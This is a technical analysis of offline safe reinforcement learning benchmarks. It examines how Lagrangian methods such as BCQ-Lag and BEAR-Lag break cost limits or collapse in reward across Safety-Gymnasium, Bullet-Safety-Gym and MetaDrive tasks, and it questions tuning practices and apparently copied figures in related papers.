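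The benchmark also averages rewards over the cost limits, including any that the method exceeded. If a method earns 0.9 while exceeding the limit of 10, and 0.5 while meeting each of the other two, its reported reward is 0.63.

The published spread doesn't show what happened at each limit either. According to the results table, each ± figure is the standard deviation over all 180 episodes. For the policy with a fixed cost of 17, that would be 0.53, purely because the limits differ. Yet BEAR-Lag's cost on BallRun is listed as 5.03 ± 0.0. A standard deviation of zero over all episodes would require episode costs of about 50, 101 and 201 at the three limits, which is implausible in a 100-step task. A policy with a cost of about 86 at every limit would give the same average with no variation between seeds, so the ± figure may measure variation between seeds instead.

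### Tuning with access to the simulator

Liu and colleagues chose their settings in three steps. They first removed the cost limit and started from the defaults in Tianshou, a reinforcement learning library. They adjusted common settings, such as the learning rate, until the agents could complete the task. They then set the cost limit to 40 and ran a grid search over safety settings, including the penalty coefficients of the Lagrangian methods. Finally, they searched over settings specific to each algorithm.

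Liu and colleagues compared settings by running the trained policies in the simulator. They wanted to measure the best the algorithms could achieve, and they note that tuning without simulator access remains an open research problem. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* criticises the wider field for extensive, undocumented tuning of this kind. Liu and colleagues disclose the practice but don't report how many settings they tried.

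Choosing settings with a simulator should make the methods look better than they would in real offline use. Suppose eight settings produce policies with true costs between 15 and 90, but the cost critics predict about 20 for each. A researcher can run all eight in the simulator to find the one with a true cost of 15, while an operator with only recorded data can't tell them apart. BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag use the same PID gains on every task, so the advantage is smaller than it would be if they were tuned separately for each one.

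Settings chosen at a limit of 40 may still work badly at other limits. For Bullet-Safety-Gym and MetaDrive, 40 is the loosest of the three limits, so the scores also cover two stricter limits that the safety search did not use. A policy whose cost is twice the limit exceeds a limit of 40 by 40, but a limit of 10 by only 10. With K_P = 0.1, the proportional term therefore adds 4.0 to λ on the episode scale at a limit of 40 and only 1.0 at a limit of 10.

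A tighter limit usually needs a larger λ, because the policy has to give up more valuable reward to meet it. Low limits are also harder because, as Liu and colleagues mention, the data contain few safe trajectories and many risky ones with high rewards. A poor score at a limit of 10 could therefore reflect unsuitable gains, scarce data or a weakness in the method itself.

### Small samples and missing measurements

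Three seeds give a rough estimate of how reliably a method trains. If one training run in four produces an unsafe policy, there is a 42% chance that all three seeds produce safe ones. Running more test episodes would not fix this, because it would only measure the same three policies more precisely.

Averaging over 20 episodes also leaves some uncertainty about each policy's cost. If episode costs have a standard deviation equal to the limit, the standard error of the average is 22% of the limit. Averaging nine policies reduces this noise in the overall score, but an individual policy with a measured cost slightly above or below its limit could be either safe or unsafe.

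Using the last iterate is realistic because an offline user cannot directly identify when in training the policy is safest, but it makes the result depend on when training stops. If the policy's cost swings between 10 and 50 as λ rises and falls, a run that stops at a low point looks safe, even though a few thousand more updates could make it look unsafe.

All the tasks are simulations, and Liu and colleagues warn that researchers could overfit their algorithms to these three suites. Good scores would not show that a method can handle real sensors, traffic or machinery. Poor scores are somewhat better evidence of real-world performance, since a method that fails with broad data and simulator-based tuning is unlikely to do well with less of both.

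The results table reports only reward and cost, not the value of λ during training or the cost critic's predictions. A normalised cost of 2 could result from an underestimated cost, a badly converted limit, or a multiplier that was still oscillating when training stopped. To tell these causes apart, researchers need a record of λ and a comparison of predicted with measured costs. OSRL makes such checks possible because it logs training runs, and its maintainers provide trained models with a script that runs them for 20 episodes and prints their average normalised reward and cost.

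## What the main results show: violations and near-zero reward

In the 2024 results from Liu and colleagues, BCQ-Lag's average cost is between two and just over three times the limit in every suite. BEAR-Lag does about as badly in two suites. In the third, MetaDrive, it stays within the limit but gets almost no reward. Each suite column below gives normalised reward and then normalised cost, and a cost above 1 is a violation.

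| Method | Safety-Gymnasium | Bullet-Safety-Gym | MetaDrive | Tasks over the limit (of 38) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC-All | 0.46 / 3.03 | 0.64 / 3.36 | 0.42 / 2.06 | 31 |
| BC-Safe | 0.34 / 0.75 | 0.52 / 0.82 | 0.18 / 0.58 | 7 |
| CDT | 0.54 / 1.06 | 0.68 / 1.04 | 0.42 / 0.80 | 17 |
| BCQ-Lag | 0.50 / 3.29 | 0.74 / 3.11 | 0.54 / 2.05 | 30 |
| BEAR-Lag | 0.39 / 2.70 | 0.48 / 3.80 | 0.02 / 0.39 | 24 |

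The totals in the last column count the tasks with an average cost above 1. Liu and colleagues report a score for every task but not these totals. A method can average below 1 and still break the tightest limit, so the totals are minimum counts of tasks with violations.

The averages in the 2023 preprint by Liu and colleagues differ because its main table covers only 23 of the 38 tasks. For example, BCQ-Lag's average MetaDrive cost is 2.05 over all nine tasks, but 1.01, just over the limit, over the three in that table.

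### Most of the violations are large

BCQ-Lag's cost is more than twice the limit on 20 tasks, and BEAR-Lag's on 19. Few results are close to the limit. BCQ-Lag has one marginal violation (1.02 times the limit, on a hard MetaDrive road with sparse traffic) and two marginally safe results (0.98 on PointGoal1 and 0.99 on PointPush2), so a different set of random seeds might change the total of 30 by two or three.

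Some tasks may be too hard for any method with the data provided. On PointButton2, CarCircle1, CarCircle2 and BallRun, none of the seven methods in the benchmark averaged below the cost limit. BCQ-Lag exceeded the limit on 26 other tasks, but at least one other method stayed below it on each of them. Chemingui and colleagues later reported high rewards under tight limits on the same benchmark, using a method that needs no offline estimate of a policy's cost. So for most tasks, the data are enough to learn a policy that meets the limit on average.

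On CarCircle, the one of the 26 tasks with the car and the safety zone, BCQ-Lag broke the cost limit and earned less reward than CDT and CPQ, which kept to it. BCQ-Lag earned 0.63 at a cost of 1.89, while CDT earned 0.75 at a cost of 0.95 and CPQ earned 0.71 at a cost of a third of the limit. BEAR-Lag also broke the limit, earning 0.74 at a cost of 2.18.

That combination is fairly rare, occurring on three more of the 26 tasks (PointCircle1, CarButton1 and SwimmerVelocity). On the remaining 22, BCQ-Lag earned more than every method that stayed below the limit, as expected from a policy that takes risks the others avoid.

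The largest violation is on HalfCheetahVelocity, where a two-legged robot has to run fast without breaking a speed limit. BCQ-Lag earned a reward of 1.05, slightly more than the best recorded trajectory, at 18.21 times the cost limit. CDT earned only slightly less, 1.00, at 0.01 times the limit, and BC-Safe earned 0.88 at 0.54 times the limit.

If a policy has the same episode cost C at all three of Safety-Gymnasium's limits, its average score is 7C/240, so a score of 18.21 corresponds to a raw cost of 624. If the cost differed between limits, it was above 624 for at least one. The highest cost of any trajectory in this dataset is 250, so for at least one limit the learned policy's cost was far higher than that of the worst recorded trajectory.

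The multiplier and the critics can't be the whole explanation, because BC-All has neither and also went beyond the data. BC-All ignores the limit, so its cost should be about the same at all three limits, and its score of 13.1 on the same task then corresponds to a raw cost of about 449. The likely cause is drift, in which an imitating robot makes a small error, reaches a speed slightly above any in the recordings, and then makes further errors because it has no example to copy. BCQ-Lag also builds its actions by imitation, so part of its violation may come from the same drift.

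The speed limit is not hard to learn online, where a multiplier can use fresh cost measurements. *OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), which introduces a library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, reports results on the same robot task with a cost limit of 25. PPO, a standard online algorithm, had an average episode cost of 919 without a multiplier and 3.4 with one. Adding the multiplier also reduced its reward from 6,922 to 2,946, a loss of more than half.

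### BCQ-Lag costs about as much as plain imitation

If the penalty in BCQ-Lag were working as intended, BCQ-Lag should have a clearly lower cost than BC-All wherever BC-All is over the limit.

On the whole, BCQ-Lag does not have lower costs than BC-All. The median cost over the 38 tasks is 2.2 for BCQ-Lag and 2.1 for BC-All. In Safety-Gymnasium, their average costs are 3.29 and 3.03, or 2.55 and 2.52 without HalfCheetahVelocity.

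The averages are similar, but results on some individual tasks differ widely. The next table sorts the 38 tasks by how BCQ-Lag's reward and cost compare with BC-All's.

| | BCQ-Lag has lower cost | BCQ-Lag has higher cost |
|---|---|---|
| BCQ-Lag has equal or higher reward | 8 tasks | 23 tasks |
| BCQ-Lag has lower reward | 5 tasks | 2 tasks |

The typical outcome is higher reward and higher cost. For example, on an easy MetaDrive road with sparse traffic, BC-All earned a reward of 0.17 at a cost of 1.54, while BCQ-Lag earned 0.78 at a cost of 5.01. The reward critic evidently changed the policy a great deal, but the penalty did not keep the cost from rising with the reward.

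When imitation is already below the cost limit, a good constrained learner should use some of the remaining allowance to earn more reward, so a higher cost than BC-All's is not always a fault. BCQ-Lag did this on PointPush1, where its reward was 0.33 against BC-All's 0.19 and its cost was 0.86 against 0.61. BC-All is below the limit on seven tasks, and BCQ-Lag stayed below it on all of them except CarPush2, where the cost was 0.90 for BC-All and 1.38 for BCQ-Lag.

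The 31 tasks on which BC-All is over the limit are a better test of the penalty, because a policy needs a lower cost than imitation to be safe on them. BCQ-Lag's cost was lower than BC-All's on 12 of these tasks and higher on 19. It got below the limit on two of them, Walker2dVelocity and an easy MetaDrive road with dense traffic. Its other six safe results are on tasks where BC-All was also safe.

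This pattern suggests that the penalty was usually too weak to offset the reward critic. The penalty may still have reduced the cost, but we can't tell because the benchmark has no results for BCQ without a multiplier. If BCQ alone would have had an average cost of 6 in Safety-Gymnasium, for example, the penalty would have cut it by nearly half, to 3.29, and BCQ-Lag would still look like imitation. Measuring the penalty's effect would require running the same code on the same data with λ fixed at zero.

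BC-All is also an imperfect reference point, because a different density-filter setting could have made BCQ-Lag look better or worse. The comparison is most useful as a practical test. Of the 31 tasks where a user would need the constraint to improve safety, adding it to BCQ produced a safe average on two.

BC-Safe, which uses the limit only to filter the data, keeps to it much better and averages below it on 31 tasks. Its two worst results are 3.38 on CarCircle2 and 3.25 on a hard MetaDrive road with sparse traffic, so deleting unsafe trajectories doesn't guarantee safety either. It also earns less reward, averaging 0.52 in Bullet-Safety-Gym compared with 0.74 for BCQ-Lag, though much of BCQ-Lag's advantage there comes from policies that break the limit.

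### Where BCQ-Lag does well

Walker2dVelocity, another running task with a speed limit, is the best evidence that the penalty can work offline. BC-All, which imitates all the data, was plainly unsafe there, with a reward of 0.79 and a cost of 3.88. BCQ-Lag earned the same reward at a cost of 0.17, a 96% reduction. The task may be easy for a safe learner, since BC-Safe and CDT got nearly the same reward at costs of 0.04 and 0.06. BEAR-Lag still failed on it, with a reward of 0.86 and a cost of 3.10.

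BCQ-Lag's CarRun result, a reward of 0.94 and a cost of 0.15, is much weaker evidence, though it looks equally good. No recorded trajectory there exceeds the loosest limit, and imitation with BC-All got a slightly higher reward of 0.97 at a cost of 0.33, so the penalty had little to correct.

BCQ-Lag earned the highest reward of any method below the limit on the navigation tasks PointGoal1, PointPush1, PointPush2 and CarGoal1. In the preprint, Liu and colleagues single out PointGoal1 as a task where BCQ-Lag combines an impressive reward with safety. It earned 0.71 there, compared with 0.65 for BC-All and 0.43 for BC-Safe. Imitation is also below the limit on all four tasks, so these results mainly show that BCQ-Lag can find extra reward when there is room under the limit.

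On the eight tasks where BCQ-Lag averages below the limit, BC-Safe does too, but BCQ-Lag has a higher mean reward (0.50 against 0.36). A user who knew in advance which tasks these were would do better with BCQ-Lag, but an offline user has no direct way to find out.

BCQ-Lag also did better than imitation on some tasks where it remained unsafe. On HopperVelocity, BallRun and CarCircle, it had higher reward and lower cost than BC-All. Its cost on CarCircle was about half that of BC-All, 1.89 compared with 3.74, but still nearly twice the limit.

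### BEAR-Lag is safe only when it earns little

BEAR-Lag exceeds the limit on fewer tasks than BCQ-Lag (24 compared with 30) only because of MetaDrive. On the other 29 tasks, BEAR-Lag exceeds the limit on 24 and BCQ-Lag on 22.

On all nine MetaDrive tasks, BEAR-Lag's average cost is below the limit, and its rewards range from −0.03 to 0.11. These policies count as over-conservative because, on each task, either CDT or BC-Safe earns a higher reward and also keeps its average cost below the limit. On an easy road with medium traffic, for example, BEAR-Lag earns a reward of 0.08 with a cost of 0.86, while CDT earns 0.45 with a cost of 0.54.

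"Conservative" may be too favorable a word for this. On the easy road with sparse traffic, BEAR-Lag and BC-Safe both earned a reward of 0.11, but BEAR-Lag's cost was 0.86 and BC-Safe's was 0.21. BEAR-Lag used most of the cost limit while making little progress, which a cautious driver would not do. If an episode ends when the car leaves the road, a car that steers off soon after the start would also collect little reward and a limited cost. We can't tell from the averages whether a car did this or drove slowly and carefully.

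The most extreme case is AntVelocity, where a four-legged robot must run without exceeding a speed limit. BEAR-Lag had a cost of 0 and a reward of −1.01, far below the score of 0 given to the lowest return in the data. Safety did not require such a low reward, since BC-Safe earned 0.98 on the same task at a cost of 0.29.

CPQ, which trains its critics differently, has the same AntVelocity score, a reward of −1.01 and a cost of 0. Both policies probably collapsed into the same useless behaviour, such as falling over or staying still, since two different algorithms are unlikely to arrive at the same degree of caution. A robot that doesn't run can't break the speed limit, so a collapsed policy gets a cost of 0.

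On BallRun, BEAR-Lag's policy had a reward of −0.47, again below that of every recorded trajectory. Its cost was 5.03, which corresponds to a raw cost of about 86, above the recorded maximum of 80. A tradeoff between reward and safety would not explain why the policy did worse than all the data on both measures.

The CarRun results are similar, although BEAR-Lag kept some of the reward. It earned a reward of 0.68 at a cost of 7.78, or about 133 per 200-step episode, while no recorded trajectory has a cost above 40. Any method that stayed near the data on this task should therefore have been close to safe. BEAR-Lag's closeness constraint evidently failed to keep the policy near the recorded behaviour, regardless of how the cost multiplier behaved.

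BEAR-Lag averaged below the limit on 14 tasks, but its reward was no higher than 0.22 on any of them. These include the nine MetaDrive tasks, as well as AntVelocity and AntRun, where its rewards were −1.01 and 0.15. The other three are Push tasks, in which a robot has to push a box to a goal and every method earns little reward. BEAR-Lag's rewards there were between 0.16 and 0.22, about the same as those of BC-All, which was also safe on all three.

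BCQ-Lag does not collapse the way BEAR-Lag does. Its lowest reward on any task is 0.04, and it averaged 0.54 on MetaDrive. Both methods use the same PID gains, so the gains alone do not explain why BEAR-Lag collapses and BCQ-Lag takes too many risks. BEAR-Lag's second multiplier is a plausible reason, but this is hard to check without recorded multiplier values. Liu and colleagues' explanation, errors in the cost critic, is equally hard to check.

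### Circle tasks in two simulators

Liu and colleagues point out that the Circle tasks in Safety-Gymnasium and Bullet-Safety-Gym are defined almost identically, yet many methods that struggle in Safety-Gymnasium can stay safe in Bullet-Safety-Gym. They suggest that Bullet's shorter episodes may make training easier. Each Safety-Gymnasium step also covers less simulated time.

The observation is correct for some methods. BC-Safe averages below the limit on two of the four Circle tasks in Safety-Gymnasium and on all four in Bullet-Safety-Gym. CPQ does so on one task in the first suite and three in the second. The observation does not hold for the Lagrangian methods, which are over the limit on all eight tasks. Their violations are smaller in Bullet-Safety-Gym, as these averages over the four tasks in each suite show.

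| Method | Circle cost, Safety-Gymnasium | Circle cost, Bullet-Safety-Gym |
|---|---|---|
| BC-All | 4.75 | 4.10 |
| BCQ-Lag | 4.20 | 2.55 |
| BEAR-Lag | 4.96 | 3.61 |

BCQ-Lag's cost is 39% lower in Bullet-Safety-Gym, while BC-All's is only slightly lower, so something about the Bullet tasks seems to help the penalty in particular. Episode length may be the reason, because the multiplier responds more weakly in longer episodes.

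However, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of episode length, because the robots and the data also differ. Two of the four Bullet robots, the drone and the ant, have no counterpart in Safety-Gymnasium's Circle tasks. The highest trajectory cost in the data is 250 over 500 steps for Safety-Gymnasium's CarCircle1 and 100 over 300 steps for Bullet's CarCircle, so the worst Safety-Gymnasium trajectory also has a higher cost per step.

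AntCircle partly tests the episode-length explanation, because it belongs to the Bullet suite but has 500 steps, as many as the Safety-Gymnasium tasks. BEAR-Lag's cost there is 5.48, its highest on any Bullet Circle task, which fits the explanation. But BCQ-Lag's cost on AntCircle is 2.87, slightly below its 3.07 on DroneCircle, which has only 300 steps. A proper test would run one robot in one simulator and change only the number of steps.

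### OmniSafe's results for BCQ-Lag

A poor result from one library could be due to a bug in its code. The OmniSafe library has its own implementation of BCQ-Lag, but not of BEAR-Lag. In its documentation, *Offline Algorithms* reports a small benchmark on PointCircle1 and CarCircle1 with a single cost limit of 25. The developers mixed safe and unsafe trajectories in proportions set by a parameter β, with a higher β meaning more safe trajectories.

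They also tested VAE-BC, an imitation method that uses a variational autoencoder and comes from the BCQ paper. VAE-BC is a better reference point for BCQ-Lag than BC-All is, because it resembles the part of BCQ-Lag that proposes actions but has no critics or multiplier.

| Task | β | VAE-BC reward | VAE-BC cost | BCQ-Lag reward | BCQ-Lag cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | 0.25 | 43.7 | 109.9 | 43.3 | 113.4 |
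| PointCircle1 | 0.50 | 42.8 | 62.3 | 44.7 | 95.1 |
| PointCircle1 | 0.75 | 40.2 | 41.3 | 42.9 | 85.4 |
| CarCircle1 | 0.25 | 19.6 | 150.5 | 18.9 | 125.4 |
| CarCircle1 | 0.50 | 18.7 | 126.0 | 18.1 | 108.1 |
| CarCircle1 | 0.75 | 17.3 | 85.5 | 17.1 | 77.5 |

BCQ-Lag exceeds the limit by a factor of three to five in all six settings. This makes it less likely that a coding error in OSRL is the main cause of the DSRL results. It also suggests that short training did not cause them, at least on these two tasks, since OmniSafe trained for a million steps and OSRL for 200,000 on Safety-Gymnasium.

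On PointCircle1, adding safe trajectories reduced cost far more for imitation learning (VAE-BC) than for BCQ-Lag. From the lowest β to the highest, VAE-BC's cost fell by 62% and BCQ-Lag's by 25%. At the highest β, BCQ-Lag earned 7% more reward than VAE-BC but had twice the cost. VAE-BC's cost of 41 was already above the limit of 25, so an effective penalty should have pushed BCQ-Lag toward lower cost, even if that reduced its reward.

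On CarCircle1, BCQ-Lag's cost was 9% to 17% lower than imitation's and its reward was slightly lower, as one would expect from a penalty. At the highest β, though, the cost reduction is smaller than the spread OmniSafe reports for either method, and meeting the limit would have required cutting imitation's cost by 71%.

The other two methods, COptiDICE and a constrained version of critic-regularised regression, also exceeded the limit in every setting. The lowest cost in the benchmark was VAE-BC's 41.3. These two tasks are evidently difficult for offline methods generally, so OmniSafe's results confirm that BCQ-Lag fails on them but give no reason to think that the multiplier is worse than the alternatives.

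## How results change with the cost limit and the data

A DSRL score combines three cost limits and comes from one dataset per task, so it can't show how a method responds when only the limit or only the data changes. The effect of changing the data is fairly clear from other tests. BCQ-Lag exceeded a cost limit of 20 on six tasks when few of its recordings were safe, but stayed within it on all six after training on better data. There is much less evidence on the effect of the limit. Liu and colleagues trained both Lagrangian methods at three limits per task for DSRL, but their results table gives only the averages.

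### What an average reveals about each limit

Costs are never negative, so the normalised cost at any one limit can be at most three times the average over the three limits. BCQ-Lag averaged 0.15 on CarRun, so its normalised cost was at most 0.45 at each limit. That is a cost of at most 4.5 at a limit of 10, 9 at a limit of 20 and 18 at a limit of 40.

By the same rule, an average of one third or less means that a method met all three limits once results are averaged over seeds. BCQ-Lag has such an average on two of the 38 tasks, CarRun and Walker2dVelocity. BEAR-Lag has one on six tasks (AntVelocity and five of the MetaDrive roads), but its normalised reward was never above 0.02 on those tasks. The averages don't show whether the methods met all three limits on the other tasks labelled "safe", six for BCQ-Lag and eight for BEAR-Lag.

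The averages also don't show whether cost follows the limit. BCQ-Lag's average of 1.89 on CarCircle could come from a policy that has a cost of about 32 at every limit, so that changing the limit has no effect. It could equally come from costs of 19, 38 and 76 at limits of 10, 20 and 40. Cost would then always be 89% above the limit, and an operator who needs a cost below 20 could train with a limit of 10.

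### A test at a limit of 10

*Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) introduced CDT and varied the cost limit, but only for CDT and for an imitation policy that takes the limit as an extra input. CDT's measured cost rose and fell with the limit and stayed below it. The imitation policy partly adapted to limits within the range of recorded costs. When the limit was higher than the cost of any recording, the imitation policy either incurred far more cost than the limit or lost a lot of reward.

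This experiment did not include the Lagrangian methods because they need retraining for each cost limit. The paper's claim that all prior methods fail to generalise across limits refers to this need for retraining. The paper doesn't report how the Lagrangian methods perform after retraining.

The paper's main comparison tests BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag on five Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks at a single cost limit of 10. The training data came from one online algorithm, PPO with a PID multiplier. The researchers raised that algorithm's cost limit as it trained (from 5 to 80 over 150 epochs on CarCircle), and the data cover a wide range of costs, so this kind of multiplier seems to respond to a changing limit online. The offline baselines used the same PID gains as in DSRL.

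Each cell below gives normalised reward and then normalised cost, with reward rescaled from the paper's range of 0 to 100.

| Task | BC-All | BCQ-Lag | BEAR-Lag | CDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntRun | 0.91 / 1.45 | 0.93 / 1.04 | 0.91 / 1.66 | 0.90 / 0.83 |
| CarCircle | 0.83 / 0.62 | 0.90 / 3.91 | 0.15 / 2.24 | 0.90 / 0.85 |
| CarRun | 0.97 / 0.01 | 0.96 / 3.21 | 0.99 / 0.09 | 0.99 / 0.45 |
| DroneCircle | 0.73 / 2.81 | 0.71 / 3.37 | 0.72 / 1.99 | 0.73 / 0.88 |
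| DroneRun | 0.50 / 0.28 | 0.48 / 1.81 | 0.19 / 0.00 | 0.64 / 0.58 |

BCQ-Lag exceeded the cost limit on all five tasks, though only slightly on AntRun. It did so even on CarCircle, CarRun and DroneRun, where imitating the whole dataset was safe. On CarRun, DroneRun and DroneCircle, it had a higher cost than imitation and earned slightly less reward.

CarRun is the oddest case, because the best recorded trajectory above the cost limit earned only about 0.5% more reward than the best one within it. With so little to gain from breaking the limit, a weak penalty can't explain the policy's cost of 3.21. The policy more likely reached situations that the recordings don't cover.

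### What the multiplier added

The same paper also reports runs of plain BCQ and BEAR on two of these datasets, which is the comparison missing from DSRL. The researchers then repeated the plain runs after removing the trajectories that both exceeded the limit and earned more reward than trajectories at the limit.

| Method and data | AntRun | DroneRun |
|---|---|---|
| BCQ, full data | 0.98 / 5.39 | 0.60 / 3.01 |
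| BCQ-Lag, full data | 0.93 / 1.04 | 0.48 / 1.81 |
| BCQ, reduced data | 0.83 / 1.19 | 0.42 / 0.51 |
| BEAR, full data | 0.91 / 1.69 | 0.42 / 0.48 |
| BEAR-Lag, full data | 0.91 / 1.66 | 0.19 / 0.00 |
| BEAR, reduced data | 0.84 / 0.55 | 0.33 / 0.00 |

Adding the Lagrange multiplier to BCQ cut cost by 81% and reward by 5% on AntRun, and cut cost by 40% and reward by 21% on DroneRun. In DSRL, BCQ-Lag's costs look similar to those of imitation learning, but plain BCQ might have had considerably higher costs on those tasks too.

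Adding the multiplier did not help BEAR on either task. On AntRun, BEAR exceeded the cost limit, and the multiplier barely changed its cost. On DroneRun, BEAR was already within the limit, and the multiplier cut its reward by more than half. These results cover only two tasks with three seeds each, and differences in tuning could explain part of the gaps.

Removing the tempting trajectories worked about as well as adding the Lagrange multiplier. With reduced data, BEAR met the cost limit on both tasks and got more reward on DroneRun than BEAR-Lag did with the full data. BCQ-Lag got higher reward and lower cost on AntRun than BCQ with reduced data, but BCQ with reduced data was the only one of the three BCQ variants to meet the limit on DroneRun.

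### Why a tighter limit makes the same data harder

Liu and colleagues measure how tempting a dataset is with a quantity ε:

ε = (highest reward among trajectories with cost ≤ κ) − (highest reward among trajectories with cost ≥ κ).

If ε is positive, the most rewarding recordings are safe, so a learner that only maximizes reward may stay within the cost limit. If ε is negative, the most rewarding recordings exceed the limit. In the experiment above, the reduction raised ε, measured as a fraction of the highest recorded return, from −0.040 to 0.189 on AntRun and from −0.281 to 0.102 on DroneRun.

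This measure also connects the data to the limit. Lowering κ leaves fewer trajectories to choose from in the first term and more in the second, so ε can fall or stay the same but never rise. Suppose a dataset has four trajectories:

| Trajectory | Cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 60 |
| B | 15 | 80 |
| C | 30 | 90 |
| D | 50 | 85 |

At a limit of 40, C is the best safe trajectory and D the only unsafe one, so ε is 90 − 85 = 5. At a limit of 20, B is the best safe trajectory and C the best unsafe one, and ε is −10. At a limit of 10, only A is safe and ε is −30. The recordings are the same at all three limits, but at a limit of 10 a learner has to give up a third of the best reward to be safe.

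Liu and colleagues conjecture that a smaller ε makes a problem harder when comparing problems within the same task. They also warn that lucky starts make ε misleading in highly random tasks. Much of Safety-Gymnasium is highly random, so ε is not a simple measure of difficulty there.

### Limits of 5 and 10

Results look worse at stricter limits partly because the reported score is the cost divided by the limit. A policy with a cost of 30 has a normalized cost of 1.5 at a limit of 20, 3 at a limit of 10 and 6 at a limit of 5, even though its behavior is the same.

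The same correction applies when comparing a strict-limit score with a DSRL average. In the Bullet and MetaDrive suites, a policy with a fixed cost C averages 7C/120 over DSRL's three limits and scores C/5 at a limit of 5, which is 24/7, or about 3.4, times as high. The factor is the same in Safety-Gymnasium at a limit of 10, because DSRL's limits there are twice as high. A method whose policy does not change with the limit should therefore score about 3.4 times its DSRL average at these strict limits.

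*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, which introduces the FOCAL method, gives BCQ-Lag results at these limits on 26 of the DSRL tasks. BCQ-Lag exceeds the limit on 25 of them. The exception is again Walker2dVelocity, where it gets a reward of 0.80 and a cost of 0.00. The paper doesn't include BEAR-Lag, which Chemingui and colleagues use as a baseline at a limit of 5.

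The next table compares the reported average costs with those predicted from DSRL using the factor of 24/7. It includes imitation of the whole dataset as a check, since the cost limit does not affect imitation.

| Suite | BCQ-Lag, predicted | BCQ-Lag, reported | Imitation, predicted | Imitation, reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium (9 tasks) | 15.3 | 12.6 | 13.6 | 7.7 |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym (8 tasks) | 10.7 | 10.6 | 11.5 | 10.6 |
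| MetaDrive (9 tasks) | 7.0 | 7.5 | 7.1 | 3.2 |

BCQ-Lag's normalized cost in Bullet-Safety-Gym rises from 3.11 to 10.63 only because the raw cost is divided by a smaller limit. The raw cost is about 53 per episode in both cases. If it had fallen in proportion to the limit, the normalized cost would have stayed near 3.

The numbers are too rough to conclude that BCQ-Lag ignores the limit. The reported cost is about a fifth of the predicted cost on AntRun and about five times the predicted cost on CarRun. The imitation results are a bigger problem because the prediction should be right for them, yet in MetaDrive their reported cost is less than half the predicted cost. Something besides the limit must differ between the two sets of results, and it could have affected BCQ-Lag as well.

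A large enough underestimate of cost would make the limit irrelevant. If the critic predicts a cost of 3 for a policy whose true cost is 53, λ falls to zero whether the limit is 5 or 40, and training ends with the same policy.

Policies trained on this data can meet the strict limits on average. FOCAL and an earlier method, FISOR, do so on all 26 tasks in the same table. Both learn which states still allow the policy to avoid every future violation, and neither uses a Lagrange multiplier. On CarCircle, FOCAL earned a reward of 0.71 at a cost of 0.00, while BCQ-Lag earned 0.68 at a cost of 8.84.

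### Signs of copied figures

Some of the ± figures in the FOCAL paper appear to come from DSRL, although the paper's caption describes them as standard deviations over three training runs. For BCQ-Lag's cost, 24 of the 26 ± figures match DSRL's to two decimal places, while all 26 means differ. On CarCircle, for example, DSRL gives 1.89 ± 1.37 and the FOCAL paper gives 8.84 ± 1.37. New runs would almost never reproduce the old standard deviations this exactly, and a smaller limit should have enlarged them, because it divides the same raw variation by a smaller number.

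The imitation results are even stronger evidence for this explanation. The paper describes this baseline as imitating the entire dataset, but all 26 of its cost spreads match DSRL's figures for BC-Safe, not BC-All.

So the spreads are almost certainly copies, and the means come from somewhere else, possibly new runs or an earlier publication. The paper takes its cost limits from the work that introduced FISOR, so its baseline means may come from there too. Until the source of the means is known, the table is weak evidence about BCQ-Lag at strict limits and shouldn't count as a replication of DSRL.

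### Removing and mislabelling trajectories

For DSRL, Liu and colleagues also retrained the benchmark's methods on altered versions of the Bullet and Safety-Gymnasium data. They plot the results as averages over each suite and describe them in general terms, so these experiments show the direction of the effects more clearly than their size.

Most methods had lower costs when trained on a larger fraction of the trajectories. The safety of BCQ-Lag and CPQ depended noticeably on the amount of data, probably because both rely on a cost critic and fewer trajectories leave more actions out of distribution. CDT performed well even with sparse data.

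Liu and colleagues next removed trajectories from one region of the cost-reward graph at a time. To create a *tempting* dataset, they discarded trajectories that were in both the upper half of the reward range and the lower half of the cost range. This left safe behaviour with low reward and risky behaviour with high reward. To create a *low-reward* dataset, they instead discarded the high-cost trajectories in the upper half of the reward range.

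In Bullet-Safety-Gym, the tempting data usually produced high rewards and high costs, while the low-reward data tended to make the methods safer. Plain BCQ and BEAR showed the same pattern on reduced data. This fits the argument that methods which stay close to their recorded data inherit its risks.

The cut doesn't depend on the cost limit, though. If the halves refer to the range of recorded costs, the lower half on CarCircle runs from 0 to 50. The tempting version then loses not only the safe trajectories but also high-reward ones that were unsafe at all three limits, so comparing the two versions doesn't cleanly separate the effect of missing safe examples from that of missing unsafe ones.

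In the last experiment, Liu and colleagues mislabelled 1%, 5% or 10% of the high-cost trajectories to look like low-cost, high-reward ones. Several methods got much worse. They single out CPQ, whose reward fell sharply and whose cost rose in Safety-Gymnasium, but don't single out either Lagrangian method.

Mislabelling should affect a cost critic less than it affects BC-Safe. Suppose a dataset has 200 trajectories with a cost of 10 and 800 with a cost of 60, the limit is 20, and 80 of the unsafe trajectories are wrongly labelled with a cost of 10. BC-Safe then copies 280 trajectories, 80 of them unsafe, and its expected cost rises from 10 to about 24. A cost critic learns from all 1,000, and the average recorded cost of the unsafe group drops only from 60 to 55. But the false labels also show a high reward for the unsafe behaviour, which can raise the reward critic's estimate of its value.

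### Changing the data and keeping BCQ-Lag

*OASIS*, by Yao, Cen and colleagues (2024), has the clearest numbers on skewed data. They altered DSRL's data for six Bullet tasks so that it contained few safe demonstrations, then trained BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag on it with a cost limit of 20.

OASIS then keeps BCQ-Lag but replaces its training data with synthetic transitions. It trains a diffusion model, which turns random noise into realistic samples step by step, on the skewed recordings. The model starts from a recorded state and generates a short sequence of states to match a requested cost and reward. A second network infers the action that leads from each state to the next, and two more predict the reward and cost of each transition.

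In this table, reward is a fraction of the highest recorded return, so it isn't comparable with DSRL's normalised reward.

| Task | Imitation | BCQ-Lag | BEAR-Lag | BCQ-Lag on OASIS data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BallRun | 0.55 / 2.04 | 0.51 / 1.96 | 0.65 / 4.38 | 0.28 / 0.79 |
| CarRun | 0.94 / 1.50 | 0.96 / 2.31 | 0.55 / 8.44 | 0.85 / 0.02 |
| DroneRun | 0.62 / 3.48 | 0.76 / 5.19 | 0.10 / 3.72 | 0.13 / 0.79 |
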